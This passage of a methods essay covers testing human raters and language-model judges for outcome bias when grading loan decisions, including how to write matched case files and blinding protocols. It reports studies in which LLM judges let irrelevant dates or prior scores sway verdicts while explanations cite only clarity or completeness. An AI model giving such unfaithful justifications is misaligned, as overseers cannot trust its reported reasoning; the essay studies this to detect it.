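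With the instruction, the reconstructed estimates were slightly lower than the original ones for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, whereas hindsight bias would have raised them. Based on one-sided confidence bounds, the drop was at least 1.2 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.8 for Sonnet 5.5, and 0.3 and 2.4 for Flash at its low and high reasoning settings. Leaving out the instruction raised the estimates by 3.9 points for Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.9 for Flash at the high setting.

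Jhang does not identify the cause of the drop. The models may have overcorrected, or they may have seen the situations before, since the dataset is public. If they overcorrected, a judge told to disregard a default might rate defaulted loans too generously, so a test of blinding should check for effects in both directions.

These results are encouraging, but they concern probabilities, not grades, and a default can lower a grade even when the judge estimates the risk correctly. The situations were also very short. A long credit file is more like the complete clinical timelines in research by Matsuura and colleagues (2026), which Jhang cites. When models saw those timelines, their judgments shifted in a way consistent with hindsight bias. Benchmarks such as *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) include a hindsight scale, but it too concerns how predictable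 events were.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), a study of AI agents, uses a design closer to an outcome pair. Nakayashiki invented 256 recurring tasks, each with two tools. A log showed that one tool had worked in 80 to 93 percent of past runs and the other in 50 to 70 percent. In the main comparison, a scripted agent chose the better tool, which then either worked or failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the latest result and the lesson before choosing a tool for the next run.

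After a chance failure, models chose the worse tool in 11.6 percent of sessions where they read the lesson written from it, and in 0.4 percent of sessions where they read an irrelevant note instead. The log showed the failure in both cases. The effect was clear in six of the eleven models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. For the other five, all Claude or GPT models, Nakayashiki ruled out an effect of 10 percentage points or more. Across all models, the effect was 4.2 points when the log included a statement that failures were independent and 18.1 points when it did not. Without that statement, a recent failure could be reasonable evidence that the tool had developed a fault, so part of the larger effect may not be an error.

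In this experiment, the outcome changed what a model wrote about a sound decision, and that text then changed a later choice. Summaries written after a default could affect a credit grade in a similar way. But when the session's instructions reported that the last run had succeeded, the same negative lesson led to the choice of the worse tool only 0.2 percent of the time. The harm came from the lesson combined with a known failure, so the experiment does not show that a slanted summary would mislead a judge who hasn't learned the result.

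Only bad luck also affected the agent's next choice. When the agent had chosen the worse tool and it happened to work, the lesson had practically no effect. Among people in the Tilburg follow-up, however, gains had a larger effect than losses, so a test of a judge needs to include both good and bad outcomes.

### Labels and earlier scores

There is much more evidence on judges that compare or score written answers. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They added a claim about each text, such as that one dated from 1950 and the other from 2025, and then swapped the claims. The texts stayed the same, so a judge that ignored the claims would have made the same choices after the swap.

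The table shows the results for the stories. The shift is the percentage-point difference between how often a judge chose the first story when that story had the recent date and when it had the old one. The last column shows how often the judge mentioned the date in its explanation.

| Judge | Shift toward the recent date | Explanations that mention the date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% |
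| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% |

This shift is a net figure. If swapping the dates moves 10 verdicts toward the recent story and 10 toward the old one, the shift is zero even though 20 verdicts changed. A mean outcome effect has the same weakness, since it can be zero when a judge is too harsh on some defaults and too lenient on others.

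A date is sometimes relevant. A medical answer from 1950 is probably out of date, so a judge that cannot check every claim has some reason to prefer a newer one. Some of GPT-4o's 30-point shift on the factual questions may therefore be defensible. Preferring a story because of its date is harder to defend, since the judge can read the whole story.

An earlier score resembles a loan result more than a date does, because the judge can learn from it whether something went well or badly. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. In one condition, the prompt also presented the text as a revision and included a "prior score", which the researchers had drawn at random from scores below 4.

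Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average when they saw this information. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. The share of texts accepted fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 percentage points for GPT-4.1. Every prior score was below the threshold, so the study cannot show whether a high prior score would have raised the ratings by as much.

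The judges were not told that the scores were random, so they had some reason to treat them as another evaluator's opinion. But a closer look at GPT-4.1 showed that the exact value of the prior score made little difference. On one creative-writing task, the model's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when it was given a prior score, and the probabilities it assigned to each possible score were nearly the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. If GPT-4.1 had been using the prior score as evidence, a 1.0 should have lowered its scores more than a 3.9 did.

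Bad news may also influence a judge even when it is irrelevant to the quality of the work. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that unrelated negative material made models disapprove more of other people's behavior. A file that describes a bakery's closure and a family's lost savings contains a lot of negative material, whether or not it reflects on the loan officer.

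The sizes of these effects cannot be applied to loan results. A default is a true and specific fact about the same loan, and it is easy to connect to something in the file, such as the bakery's dependence on one street, so it could influence a judge more than a made-up date does. But a model's training data probably contains many warnings against judging decisions by their results, and far fewer about prior scores, which could make a default less influential. Because the effects differed greatly between judges, a result for one model is weak evidence about another, and a bank that replaces its judge should repeat the test.

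### Telling the judge to ignore what it has seen

Telling a judge to disregard the result is much easier than editing case files. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a similar warning with GPT-4.1 on one summarization task, instructing the judge to use only the rubric and to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata.

| Prompt | Score without the metadata | Score with the metadata | Difference |
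|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

The bias remained after the warning, which raised the scores with metadata from 3.82 to 4.04 but raised the scores without metadata by slightly more. Looking only at the scores with metadata would therefore make the warning seem effective. Making the judge analyze each criterion separately increased the bias. With the warning, the exact value of the prior score no longer mattered, but the presence of a prior score still lowered the rating.

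The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted messages into three categories for a compliance system, a task more like labeling a loan sound or unsound. For 219 messages, the judge saw a wrong label presented as an earlier verdict. With the standard prompt, the wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. With the warning, its accuracy was 74.4 percent both with and without the wrong label. The confidence interval for that difference runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6, so a modest loss is still possible.

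Another 222 messages carried genuine mistakes by an earlier classifier. With the standard prompt, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of them when it did not see the old label and 11.3 percent when it did. With the warning, the drop was smaller, from 29.7 to 22.5 percent.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compares instructions of this kind with real blinding. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, including loan applications, with and without the person's race and gender. They measured how much this information changed each model's answers from those it gave without it, using the logarithm of the odds of "yes" to "no".

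For GPT-4.1, the average distance was 3.85, meaning the odds changed by a factor of about 47. The distance rose to 4.64 when the model was told to ignore race and gender, and to 9.24 when it was asked what it would have decided if it had not known them. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. The instructions clearly did not reproduce the blinded answers, although a change in the odds may not reverse an answer if the model is already almost certain.

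Yet the same instructions partly reduced the systematic differences between racial groups and between men and women. The answers moved closer to each other but further from what the model would have said without the information. Similarly, an instruction might lead a model to give a loan decision the same grade whether it sees repayment or default, but make both grades too high. Comparing only those two grades would not reveal the error.

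Christian and Mazor also included a redacted version of the case in the conversation and told the model to answer as if it had never seen the original. GPT-4.1's answers still differed from the blinded ones by 7.25 on average. A judge is not blinded if it reads the full loan file, removes any mention of the default and then grades the loan in the same conversation, so the redacted file has to go to a fresh session.

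Someone still has to check the redaction. When the models could send a redacted prompt to a fresh copy of themselves, they often left in traces of the information they were supposed to remove. After they were told to ignore race and gender, 33 percent of GPT-4.1's redacted prompts and 78 percent of Qwen's still contained gendered pronouns. Traces of a loan default can be much harder to spot than a pronoun.

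### Correct answers with bad reasoning

Language-model judges are also known to overlook logical errors in an argument because the final result is correct. This weakness, called fallacy oversight, resembles outcome bias more closely. CALM, a framework by Ye and colleagues, covers this and eleven other biases, according to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026). *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) extends CALM's tests to eight typed decision models, another type of automated judge, and compares them with seven language-model judges on the same prompts.

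A judge with this weakness might approve a careless credit analysis because the borrower repaid. Repayment is very weak evidence of careful analysis, since borrowers in the earlier example repay 88 percent of carelessly approved loans. A judge may have learned to rate reasoning highly when it leads to the correct answer to a mathematics problem, which is usually strong evidence of sound reasoning because few wrong methods produce the right number. It could then make the mistake of rating a credit analysis highly because the loan was repaid.

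Finding fallacy oversight would not show that the judge marks down sound arguments after bad results, which is the other half of outcome bias. A judge can also miss an error because it is bad at finding errors, whatever the final answer. To tell whether the result affected the judgment, a tester has to show the judge the same reasoning with a good result and with a bad one.

*trajectory-judge* (2026) makes a similar point about judges of AI agents. It examines whether a judge can detect faults in an agent's process that leave the agent's final reply unchanged, and warns that without paired cases, detection rates can make a judge seem to have an ability it lacks. For example, if careless loans default more often, a judge that calls every defaulted loan careless will appear to have some skill at recognizing carelessness.

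### Why a judge's explanation cannot replace a paired test

A judge's explanations may not reveal whether the result influenced it. In Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment with stories, reading the explanations would almost never have revealed the date's influence. The date moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, but its explanations never mentioned it. An earlier paper, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), found no mention of any label in the explanations of GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 72 percent of the time when the first was labeled as new and the second as old, and 42 percent of the time when the labels were reversed. In both cases it justified its choices by qualities such as clarity and completeness.

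The prompt limited the judges to a brief reason why the chosen answer was better, so longer explanations might reveal more of what influenced them. But mentioning the information does not prevent the bias. On the factual questions, the date appeared in 46 percent of Gemma 3 27B's explanations and 57 percent of Qwen3 235B's, yet their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points, respectively.

A more basic problem is that an explanation covers one grade, while outcome bias is a difference between two, so better explanations would not solve it. Suppose a judge who is told that the bakery defaulted writes that its reliance on one street was a serious risk. When told instead that the bakery repaid, the judge writes that its clean repayment record outweighed that risk. Each explanation is reasonable and describes the file accurately. Only someone who reads both can see that the judge weighed the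 same facts differently to suit the outcome.

A judge may also mention the default and still give the grade it would have given without knowing about it, so counting references to the result can suggest a bias that isn't there. Explanations can help a tester find which details in a file revealed a hidden result, but the tester has to compare grades given with and without the result to see whether it made a difference.

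### When the model recognizes the test

Baron and Hershey's bypass case is a risky choice for a quick test, because the human results are well known and may have been in the model's training data. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, includes both versions of the case and the results. Its participants rated the decision 1.66 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died.

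A model that has seen this material could give equal ratings because it has learned that the outcome should not count, yet still let the outcome affect its rating of a loan. It could also reproduce the gap in human ratings because it has seen how people answered. So whether or not a model shows an outcome effect on a famous case, the result is poor evidence about unfamiliar cases. Nobody appears to have measured how much recognizing a case changes the effect of outcomes on a model's ratings.

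A model may also notice that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the case before. Almeida and colleagues described the model in its instructions as an artificial intelligence that "reacts to vignettes on psychological scales", which made it nearly obvious that this was an experiment. They also told it to answer with numbers and not to explain its reasoning. A model judging credit decisions for a bank would receive a long file and a grading form, and it might react quite differently to learning that a borrower defaulted.

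Jhang's situations had no such introduction, but asking a judge to set aside a known outcome strongly hints at what the question is testing. A short story that ends with a sentence about success or failure gives a similar hint. A tester can reduce both problems by writing new cases and presenting them in the format, and with the instructions, that the judge will get in normal use. If the cases involve real companies, a model may still remember what happened to them.

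## Writing case files that differ only in their result

A bank's archive never contains the same loan with both results, because the borrower either repaid or defaulted. A tester therefore has to write outcome pairs, each made up of two files on the same loan with different results. The safest order is to fix the decision, set out all the ex ante information (what the decision maker knew or could have known at the time), and then give each file a different result that chance alone decides. The tester then checks that the two files differ in nothing else.

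### A loan that repays or defaults

In this example, both versions of the file begin with the same text.

> A furniture maker with 14 employees asks a bank for a one-year loan of $100,000 to buy timber. The bank would charge 9 percent interest and pays 4 percent for the money it lends. It wants the highest expected profit, and a loss on one loan of this size would not endanger it. The loan officer has read three years of the firm's audited accounts, called its main customers and confirmed that it has never missed a payment. The bank requires no other checks, and none would have revealed anything relevant. Of every 100 borrowers like this one, 4 default within the year, for reasons that nobody can identify in advance. When a borrower defaults, the bank loses half the principal and all the interest. Another department manages loans after approval. The officer approves the loan.

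One version ends with repayment.

> Twelve months later, the firm has repaid all the principal and interest. After its funding cost, the bank has made $5,000.

The other ends with default.

> Twelve months later, the firm has repaid half of the principal and none of the interest. The bank has lost $54,000, including its funding cost.

The $5,000 profit is the $9,000 in interest minus $4,000 in funding costs. The $54,000 loss is the lost half of the principal plus the same $4,000. The expected profit is 0.96 × $5,000 − 0.04 × $54,000, or $2,640, so the approval was sound, as it would have been at any default probability below about 8.5 percent (5,000/59,000). The tester should keep this calculation out of the file, because a rater who reads it can copy the answer instead of judging the decision.

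Some sentences in the file rule out reasonable uses of the result. In a pilot study, Baron and Hershey did not specify that someone other than the physician would perform the operation, and participants cited the physician's surgical skill as a reason for counting the result. The same problem arises if the loan officer manages the loan after approval, so in this file another department does that. The bank's aim also matters, because a rater who thinks the bank should avoid losses above all else could object to almost any loan.

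### Describing the officer's checks

The sentences about the officer's checks matter most, because people tend to assume carelessness when a story omits how careful someone was. Nobes and Martin (2021), in *They Should Have Known Better*, told 343 people about a driver who steers through a pile of leaves because her brother asks her to. The pile hides either sticks or two children, who die. Some people read nothing about how careful she was, and others read that she had forgotten that children often play in leaf piles there. The two groups' ratings of her negligence did not differ significantly. People also rated her as more negligent when the children died.

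If a loan file doesn't mention the officer's checks, raters may assume the officer skipped some of them, especially if the loan defaulted. The outcome effect would then reflect guesses about missing facts as well as outcome bias.

In *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) found that this effect can be much smaller when the person clearly wasn't careless. In their second experiment, a homeowner hears noises upstairs and goes to look with a gun, with a baseball bat or unarmed. He either disturbs a burglar, who comes to no harm, or causes the death of a family friend. When he was armed, people rated him as more negligent and more blameworthy after the death. When he was unarmed, the result had no significant effect on ratings of negligence, blame, wrongness or punishment. However, only about 80 people read the unarmed version,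 so the experiment could have missed a small effect, and an earlier study with a similar story did find one.

Nobes and colleagues suggest that an ending can also change a judgment by raising a possibility the reader had not considered. People who read about the burglar may never have thought that the intruder could be innocent. Those who read about the friend learned of this possibility from the ending and had reason to reconsider whether taking a weapon was wise. To avoid this, the shared text should mention both possible results. Everyone who reads the loan file learns about the 4 percent risk and the cost of a default before reaching the ending.

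The case file should also state the officer's checks as facts. In the original homeowner story, the events came from the man's own testimony, which a reader might doubt. Nobes and colleagues gave half of the 300 people in their first experiment a factual version, and the average ratings barely changed. Even so, a reader has more reason to suspect that the officer skipped the accounts if the file says "the officer reports having read the accounts" instead of "the officer has read the accounts", and that suspicion may grow after a default.

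### An investment with equal gains and losses

The possible loss on the loan is almost eleven times the possible gain. That is normal in lending, but it makes reactions to repayment and default hard to compare. If a default lowers ratings more than repayment raises them, the size of the loss could be the cause. An investment case can avoid this problem by making the gain and the loss equal.

> An endowment with $100 million wants the highest expected return on a small part of its money. Its investment officer can put $100,000 into a one-year Treasury bill that earns $3,000, or use the money to back a contract with a hydroelectric company that wants protection against dry summers. The contract gains $20,000 if summer rainfall at a weather station passes a set level, and loses $20,000 otherwise. Three independent forecasters each put the chance of a gain at 65 percent, and no better forecast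 exists. The officer chooses the contract.

The versions end with a gain or a loss of $20,000. The expected gain is 0.65 × $20,000 − 0.35 × $20,000, or $6,000, which is twice what the bill earns. Rainfall is a better source of chance than a share price, because a rater can suspect that a good analyst would have foreseen a fall in the price.

The rejected option, the Treasury bill, earns the same amount in both versions, so it cannot affect the comparison. When the rejected option is the risky one, its result has to be the same in both versions or absent from both, unless the tester wants to study its influence. The tester can do that with a pair of files about a rejected applicant who borrows elsewhere, repaying in one version and defaulting in the other. Repayment makes the rejection look bad, so the tester has to count default as the good outcome.

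### Stated and estimated probabilities

Stating the probability removes a good reason for raters to change their estimate of the risk after a default, but they may not use the figure. When Kneer and Skoczeń told participants that an expert had put the chance of a flood at 5 percent, more than half still gave a higher figure afterwards. Some may have struggled with the on-screen slider, which Kneer and Skoczeń found hard to set precisely. Asking people to type a number avoids that problem.

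A question such as "Out of 100 borrowers like this one, how many default?" can check that raters have understood the stated default rate. It should come before the ending, because a rater who has just read about a default may remember 4 percent as 10, and excluding raters for that mistake would remove some of the bias the test is supposed to measure.

A second set of cases should omit the probability and let raters estimate the risk from the accounts and repayment history, as they would with most real credit files. This makes the task more realistic, but the outcome effect is harder to interpret because it can include more than outcome bias.

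Conflicting evidence is a possible compromise. In some of their medical cases, Baron and Hershey replaced the single 8 percent risk of death with estimates from two equally credible studies, one of 12 percent and the other of 4 percent. This made no significant difference to the outcome effect, but the comparison was weak because it included only 29 students. When students predicted the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, the effect averaged about 7 points with conflicting studies and about 1 point with a single figure.

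The probability itself may also matter. The table shows average ratings of decisions to gamble in Baron and Hershey's third experiment, on a scale from −30 to 30.

| Chance of winning | Rating after a win | Rating after a loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.5 | −6.5 | 14.0 |
| 50% | 3.0 | −8.9 | 11.9 |
| 20% | 12.6 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 10% | 2.1 | −4.2 | 6.3 |

The effect was larger when a win was more likely. The prizes and the rejected options also varied, so the chance of winning may not be the reason. Still, results from testing a protocol only on loans with a 4 percent risk may not apply to much riskier ones.

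### Invented and real companies

A tester who uses a real company has to invent at least one of the two endings. Raters who know the company may notice an invented ending or remember the true result. Invented companies avoid both problems if the tester checks that no real company has the same name or an unmistakably similar history. To keep the cases plausible, the tester can take financial ratios from real files and change the industry, place and dates.

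One good pair of case files is not enough, whichever kind of company it involves. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, the difference between the successful and the failed version ranged from −0.05 to 1.23 points across the seven pairs. A tester who had written only one of those pairs could have found no bias, or almost twice the average bias.

### How a pair goes wrong

Kneer and Skoczeń's flood story is useful for legal questions but would make a poor outcome pair, because its two endings differ in more than whether the flood happens. The ending without a flood has 34 words and mentions that the workers are glad about their new kitchens, which suggests they approve of the decision. The ending with the flood has 49 words and describes the "slow and painful death" of a worker and his two children. It also says that nobody saw the downpour coming, which should partly excuse the farmer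 and has no equivalent in the other ending. Their main results also held in a second story, about a driver speeding through an intersection, so the wording probably doesn't explain all of the effect.

The two endings of the loan case are each 25 words long and don't describe anyone's feelings. A default produces more paperwork than a repayment, so if the tester adds the result, with its letters and account entries, before redaction, the repaid version needs about as many later documents as the default version, such as statements and a closing letter.

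Stating the cause of a default can do more harm than including sad details. Suppose the bad version said that the furniture maker defaulted because its largest customer went bankrupt. A rater could see that the officer had called the main customers and wonder why the officer hadn't asked about their finances. The ending would then imply that there was a missed warning sign. If the file gives no cause, raters may imagine one, so the shared text states that nobody can identify the reasons for these defaults in advance.

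A line-by-line comparison tool can confirm that the files are identical up to the decision, but it can't detect what the wording implies. A few people should therefore also read one version each and list anything the officer should have done differently. If readers of the default version mention collateral, for example, the tester can add to both versions that the bank doesn't take collateral on loans of this kind. That rules out the objection, whether the wording or bias prompted it.

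Some raters may still not believe that the officer did everything properly. Baron and Hershey regard this as bias too, if the rater has no good reason for it.

### What to ask the raters

The main question should be about the decision and should be the same for every rater. For the loan, it could read as follows.

> Consider what the loan officer knew or could have found out when making the decision. How good was the decision to approve this loan?

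The question doesn't mention the result, even to tell raters to ignore it. That instruction would be a second treatment on top of the blinding, and it could lead blinded raters to suspect that the tester had hidden something.

Baron and Hershey's scale from −3 to 3 is a good starting point because each number is defined. A 2 means that the decision was correct, all things considered, and a 1 means that it was correct but the opposite would also have been reasonable. To give a 3 or a −3, however, a rater has to decide whether a choice was "inexcusable", which adds blame to the rating. For the loan, 3 could instead mean that approval was clearly right, 0 that approval and rejection were equally good, and −3 that approval was clearly wrong.

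Raters who see the result should get a separate question only after they have submitted the first rating: "How satisfied are you with how the loan turned out?" Separate questions did not remove the bias in the follow-up to the Tilburg experiment, but they make it harder to attribute the bias to raters misunderstanding what they were rating. The second question also shows whether raters noticed the ending. If they are equally satisfied with repayment and default, the lack of an outcome effect on the first question means little.

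Small differences in wording may matter for blame as well. Nobes and colleagues suggest that some earlier studies found larger outcome effects on blame because they asked how much blame a person deserved, which people may have taken to mean blame for the result. In their own study, they asked how blameworthy the homeowner was for his actions. This explanation is doubtful, because Nobes and Martin had asked how blameworthy the driver was "for the way things turned out", and the outcome effect on blame was small there too. Naming the decision in the question is still worthwhile, since it takes no extra work.

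Nobes and Martin also recommend measuring how negligent people think someone was, even when the story makes this clear. For the loan, a third question could ask how careful the officer was, from 0 ("as careful as possible") to 10 ("should have been much more careful"). If raters give a higher number after a default than after repayment, they are inferring carelessness that the file rules out. The answers can't show whether that belief lowered the rating of the decision or raters formed it afterwards to justify a low rating.

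A language-model judge should answer each question in a fresh session, so that its answer to one does not influence the next.

### Clearly sound and clearly unsound decisions

A blinding protocol could remove the outcome effect by deleting so much information that raters can no longer judge the decisions. To detect this, the tester needs some decisions whose quality is obvious, each written in one version with a good result and another with a bad result. In the loan case, the tester can vary the default probability to produce decisions of different quality.

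| Version | Chance of default | Officer's checks | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly sound | 1% | All completed | $4,410 |
| Main example | 4% | All completed | $2,640 |
| Close call | 8% | All completed | $280 |
| Clearly unsound | 30% | Accounts not read | −$12,700 |

Raters who see the blinded files should rate the 1 percent loan well above the 30 percent loan. The close call is useful because its ratings can move in either direction, while ratings of obvious decisions may stay near the ends of the scale whatever the result. Baron and Hershey chose the 8 percent risk of death in their bypass case for a similar reason, after pilot tests showed that it made the decision seem difficult.

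The table leaves out a careless approval of a good loan because experts could reasonably disagree about whether the approval was sound. Some would say it wasn't, because the officer didn't read the accounts, and others would say it was, because the loan was worth making.

The difference between the sound and unsound cases has to be large. In Nobes and Martin's study, the driver either forgot that children play in leaf piles or knew it and drove through anyway, and people rated her about equally negligent in both versions. The homeowner's weapon made a much clearer difference in Nobes and colleagues' second experiment. On a scale from 0 to 10, his average negligence rating was 6.96 with the gun, 5.06 with the bat and 1.31 when he was unarmed.

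Raters must also be able to see the flaw without doing a calculation. Baron and Hershey described a woman with a 5 percent chance of cancer, whose physician would treat her immediately only if the chance reached 20 percent. An X-ray would detect 80 percent of cancers but also give a false alarm in 20 percent of healthy patients. After a positive result, the chance of cancer would be only 0.04/(0.04 + 0.19), or about 17 percent. The X-ray could not change the treatment, so ordering it was a mistake. Yet on the scale from −30 to 30, students rated ordering it 11.2 and 16.8 on average, depending on the outcome, and skipping it −9.3 and −1.0. If a tester used this as a reference case, raters would seem unable to recognize a good decision when they had only missed a calculation.

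Experienced loan officers are well suited to try out the reference cases before the test. They should get a fixed fee, because Cole, Kanz and Klapper found in an experiment with commercial bank loan officers that incentive pay can distort even experienced professionals' assessments of credit risk. A reference case is worth keeping only if nearly all the officers put it on the intended side of zero when they read a version without the result.

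## Choosing the comparison groups

Even a perfect outcome pair can produce a test that every protocol would pass. Suppose the two files on the furniture maker's loan differ only in a field labeled "Status at maturity", and the blinding protocol deletes that field. Blinded raters then read identical files, so their average ratings can differ only by chance. A language model that always gives the same answer to the same text would show an outcome effect of exactly zero. The test would confirm that the protocol removes that field, but not that it can remove outcome information elsewhere in the file, such as in an email from the collections department.

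### Adding the result before redaction

The file therefore has to contain the result before redaction, along with everything the result would have produced at a real bank. The default version needs reminder letters, an email from collections, a statement with an unpaid balance and a summary by someone who knew the firm had defaulted. The repaid version needs matching documents, including a summary by someone who knew the firm had repaid.

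Summaries are the hardest part to invent, because the tester may exaggerate the slant or leave it out. A better method is to give the same facts to several credit staff who don't know the purpose, tell half that the firm repaid and half that it defaulted, and ask each to write the summary. If a language model writes the bank's summaries, the tester can have it write these too, in separate sessions.

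In a few pairs, the tester can leave the default file longer than the other, as it usually is in a real archive, to check whether blinding removes the difference in length.

The usual staff or software should then redact both full files under the usual instructions, with the files mixed in among ordinary ones so that nobody takes special care. Different people should redact the two versions of a case, since anyone who sees both will know exactly what to remove. The tester should assign the versions at random, because otherwise the most careful redactor might get all the defaults.

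The tester then compares the two blinded files line by line. If they are identical, the protocol has removed every trace of the outcome from that pair, and the tester can record a residual outcome bias of zero without paying anyone to rate it. The average should include these zeros, because leaving them out would make the protocol look worse than it is. If the files differ, the tester can find out whether the difference matters only by having them rated.

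### Five groups

The basic design has five groups of raters. The averages in this table are invented, on the scale from −3 to 3.

| Group | What the raters read | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Open good | The full file, with repayment | 1.9 |
| Open bad | The full file, with default | 0.7 |
| Blinded good | The repayment file after redaction | 1.2 |
| Blinded bad | The default file after redaction | 1.0 |
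| No-outcome baseline | A file that ends on the day of approval | 1.6 |

In the open condition, the outcome effect is 1.9 − 0.7, or 1.2 points. The residual outcome bias, which is the effect in the blinded condition, is 0.2 points. The protocol removed 1.0 of the 1.2 points, or 83 percent.

Compared with the baseline, repayment raised the rating by 0.3 points and default lowered it by 0.9, so most of the open effect comes from these raters marking decisions down for bad luck.

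The baseline group also reveals a problem that the other four groups would miss. Both blinded versions score below the baseline, by 0.5 points on average, so the protocol makes a sound approval look worse. It may have deleted evidence of the officer's checks along with the later letters. Raters may also take blacked-out passages as a sign of trouble, much as Brownback and Kuhn's principals seemed to treat a hidden die roll as a loss. The tester can check by running the baseline file through the protocol. That file contains no result to remove, so if its rating also falls, the protocol is deleting information that raters need.

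The test needs open groups even though everyone already expects visible results to influence ratings. Suppose a tester ran only the blinded groups and both averaged 1.2. The protocol may have worked, or the raters may have skimmed the files, or the approval may have been so obviously sound that nothing could change its rating. The open groups read the same cases and answer the same question, so an outcome effect there shows that the test can detect bias. The Tilburg experiment and Brownback and Kuhn's die game both compared people who knew the result with people who didn't, which makes the small effects in their hidden-outcome groups informative.

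If the open effect is also close to zero, the test provides almost no evidence about the protocol. This could happen with a language-model judge whose ratings depend little on results. The tester can then give the same files to a judge or a group of people known to be more easily influenced by results. If their ratings differ clearly with the outcome in the open condition but not in the blinded one, the protocol is partly responsible.

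### One version or both for each rater

Showing each rater both versions of a case requires fewer raters. It also cancels out differences in harshness, because a harsh rater is harsh about both files. But raters who see both versions can compare them, and this can change their ratings.

Kneer and Skoczeń measured this as part of ten experiments with 2,043 people, five using the flood story and five using the story about a speeding driver. In one flood experiment, 169 people each read one ending. In another, 84 people read about two farmers side by side, one lucky and one unlucky, and every question named both. The outcome effect on blame was 0.70 standard deviations among people who saw one ending and 0.49 among those who saw both. For punishment, it fell from 1.18 to 0.63. For negligence, which is closer to decision quality, it fell from 0.61 to a very small effect. About four in five people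 who saw both farmers rated them as equally negligent.

Kneer and Skoczeń take this drop as evidence that the larger effect is a bias. When people can see that two farmers differ only in luck, most don't think luck should affect how negligent each farmer was. If results were part of what people mean by negligence, the effect should remain when they compare the farmers, as much of it does for punishment. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because some people may give matching answers just to appear consistent.

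Reviewers ordinarily see one file with one result, so showing raters both versions of a file would make the measured effect of knowing the outcome too small in the unblinded condition. In the blinded condition, it could make the measured effect too large, because a rater who compares two redacted files on the same loan can spot a leftover date or phrase that nobody would notice in a single file.

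People who see both versions may not guess the purpose of a test. *Reply to decision letter reviews*, by Aiyer and colleagues, cites research suggesting that this is hard even for people who see every version of a study. Memory may be the bigger problem, as many of Baron and Hershey's students repeated their earlier rating.

Aiyer and colleagues used the opposite design, showing each person one version of one story. In the same exchange, the journal's editor objected that a modern study shouldn't rely on a single scenario. A tester can avoid both problems by giving each rater many cases but only one version of each. With 20 loans, half of the raters get the good version of loans 1 to 10 and the bad version of loans 11 to 20, and the other half get the reverse. Each rater's harshness then affects the ratings of good and bad versions equally.

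Each person should stay in either the open or the blinded condition throughout. Someone who has just read five files that end in repayment or default will probably look for the ending in the sixth.

### Fresh sessions for model judges

A language-model judge makes this choice much easier. The model doesn't remember files it graded in other sessions, so the tester can give it each version of every case in a new session and subtract one rating from the other. The same rater then grades both versions without comparing them side by side. In the experiment by Almeida and colleagues, side-by-side comparison made the outcome's effect on GPT-4's negligence ratings disappear.

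The sessions have to share no information. A memory feature, a shared set of notes or a prompt that contains several files can carry information from one version of a loan to the other. If the bank's judge normally grades loans in batches of 20, the tester should test it in batches too, because the results of earlier loans could affect the grades of later ones. The two versions of one loan shouldn't appear in the same batch.

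Most models' answers vary slightly when they are given the same file again, so each version needs several sessions. The tester still needs many different cases, because a thousand sessions on the furniture maker's loan would measure the judge's bias on that loan precisely but reveal little about its bias on a restaurant's. The tester should also run the five groups in random order over the same period, so that an update to the model affects all of them equally.

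### When half of the loans default

When a rater reads many open files from outcome pairs, the stated default risk contradicts the outcomes. Each file lists a 4 percent chance of default, but half of the loans default because the tester needs equal numbers of good and bad outcomes. If the 4 percent figure were right and the defaults were independent, the chance of 10 or more defaults in 20 loans would be about one in 750 million. A sensible rater will therefore stop believing the figure long before the twentieth file.

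The rater then has good reason to mark the approvals down, because officers who rely on figures that are so badly wrong may not be doing their jobs. A default also becomes evidence that this loan was riskier than its file indicates. The outcome effect would include that justified inference as well as outcome bias, and careful wording in each file can't prevent this.

One solution is to give each person a single open file. One default on a loan with a 4 percent chance of default is unlucky but believable, and the rater never learns that half of the other raters also read about a default. Kneer and Skoczeń avoided the contradiction this way: half of the participants who got the expert's figure read about a flood, but each of them read about only one farm. This is the cleanest design for human raters, but also the most expensive. With a language-model judge, it costs almost nothing to use a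 fresh session for each file.

Another solution is to keep defaults at the rate stated in the files. A rater would then see about one default in 25 loans, so collecting 200 ratings of defaulted loans would take about 5,000 ratings in total. That is realistic for a language model but not for most credit departments.

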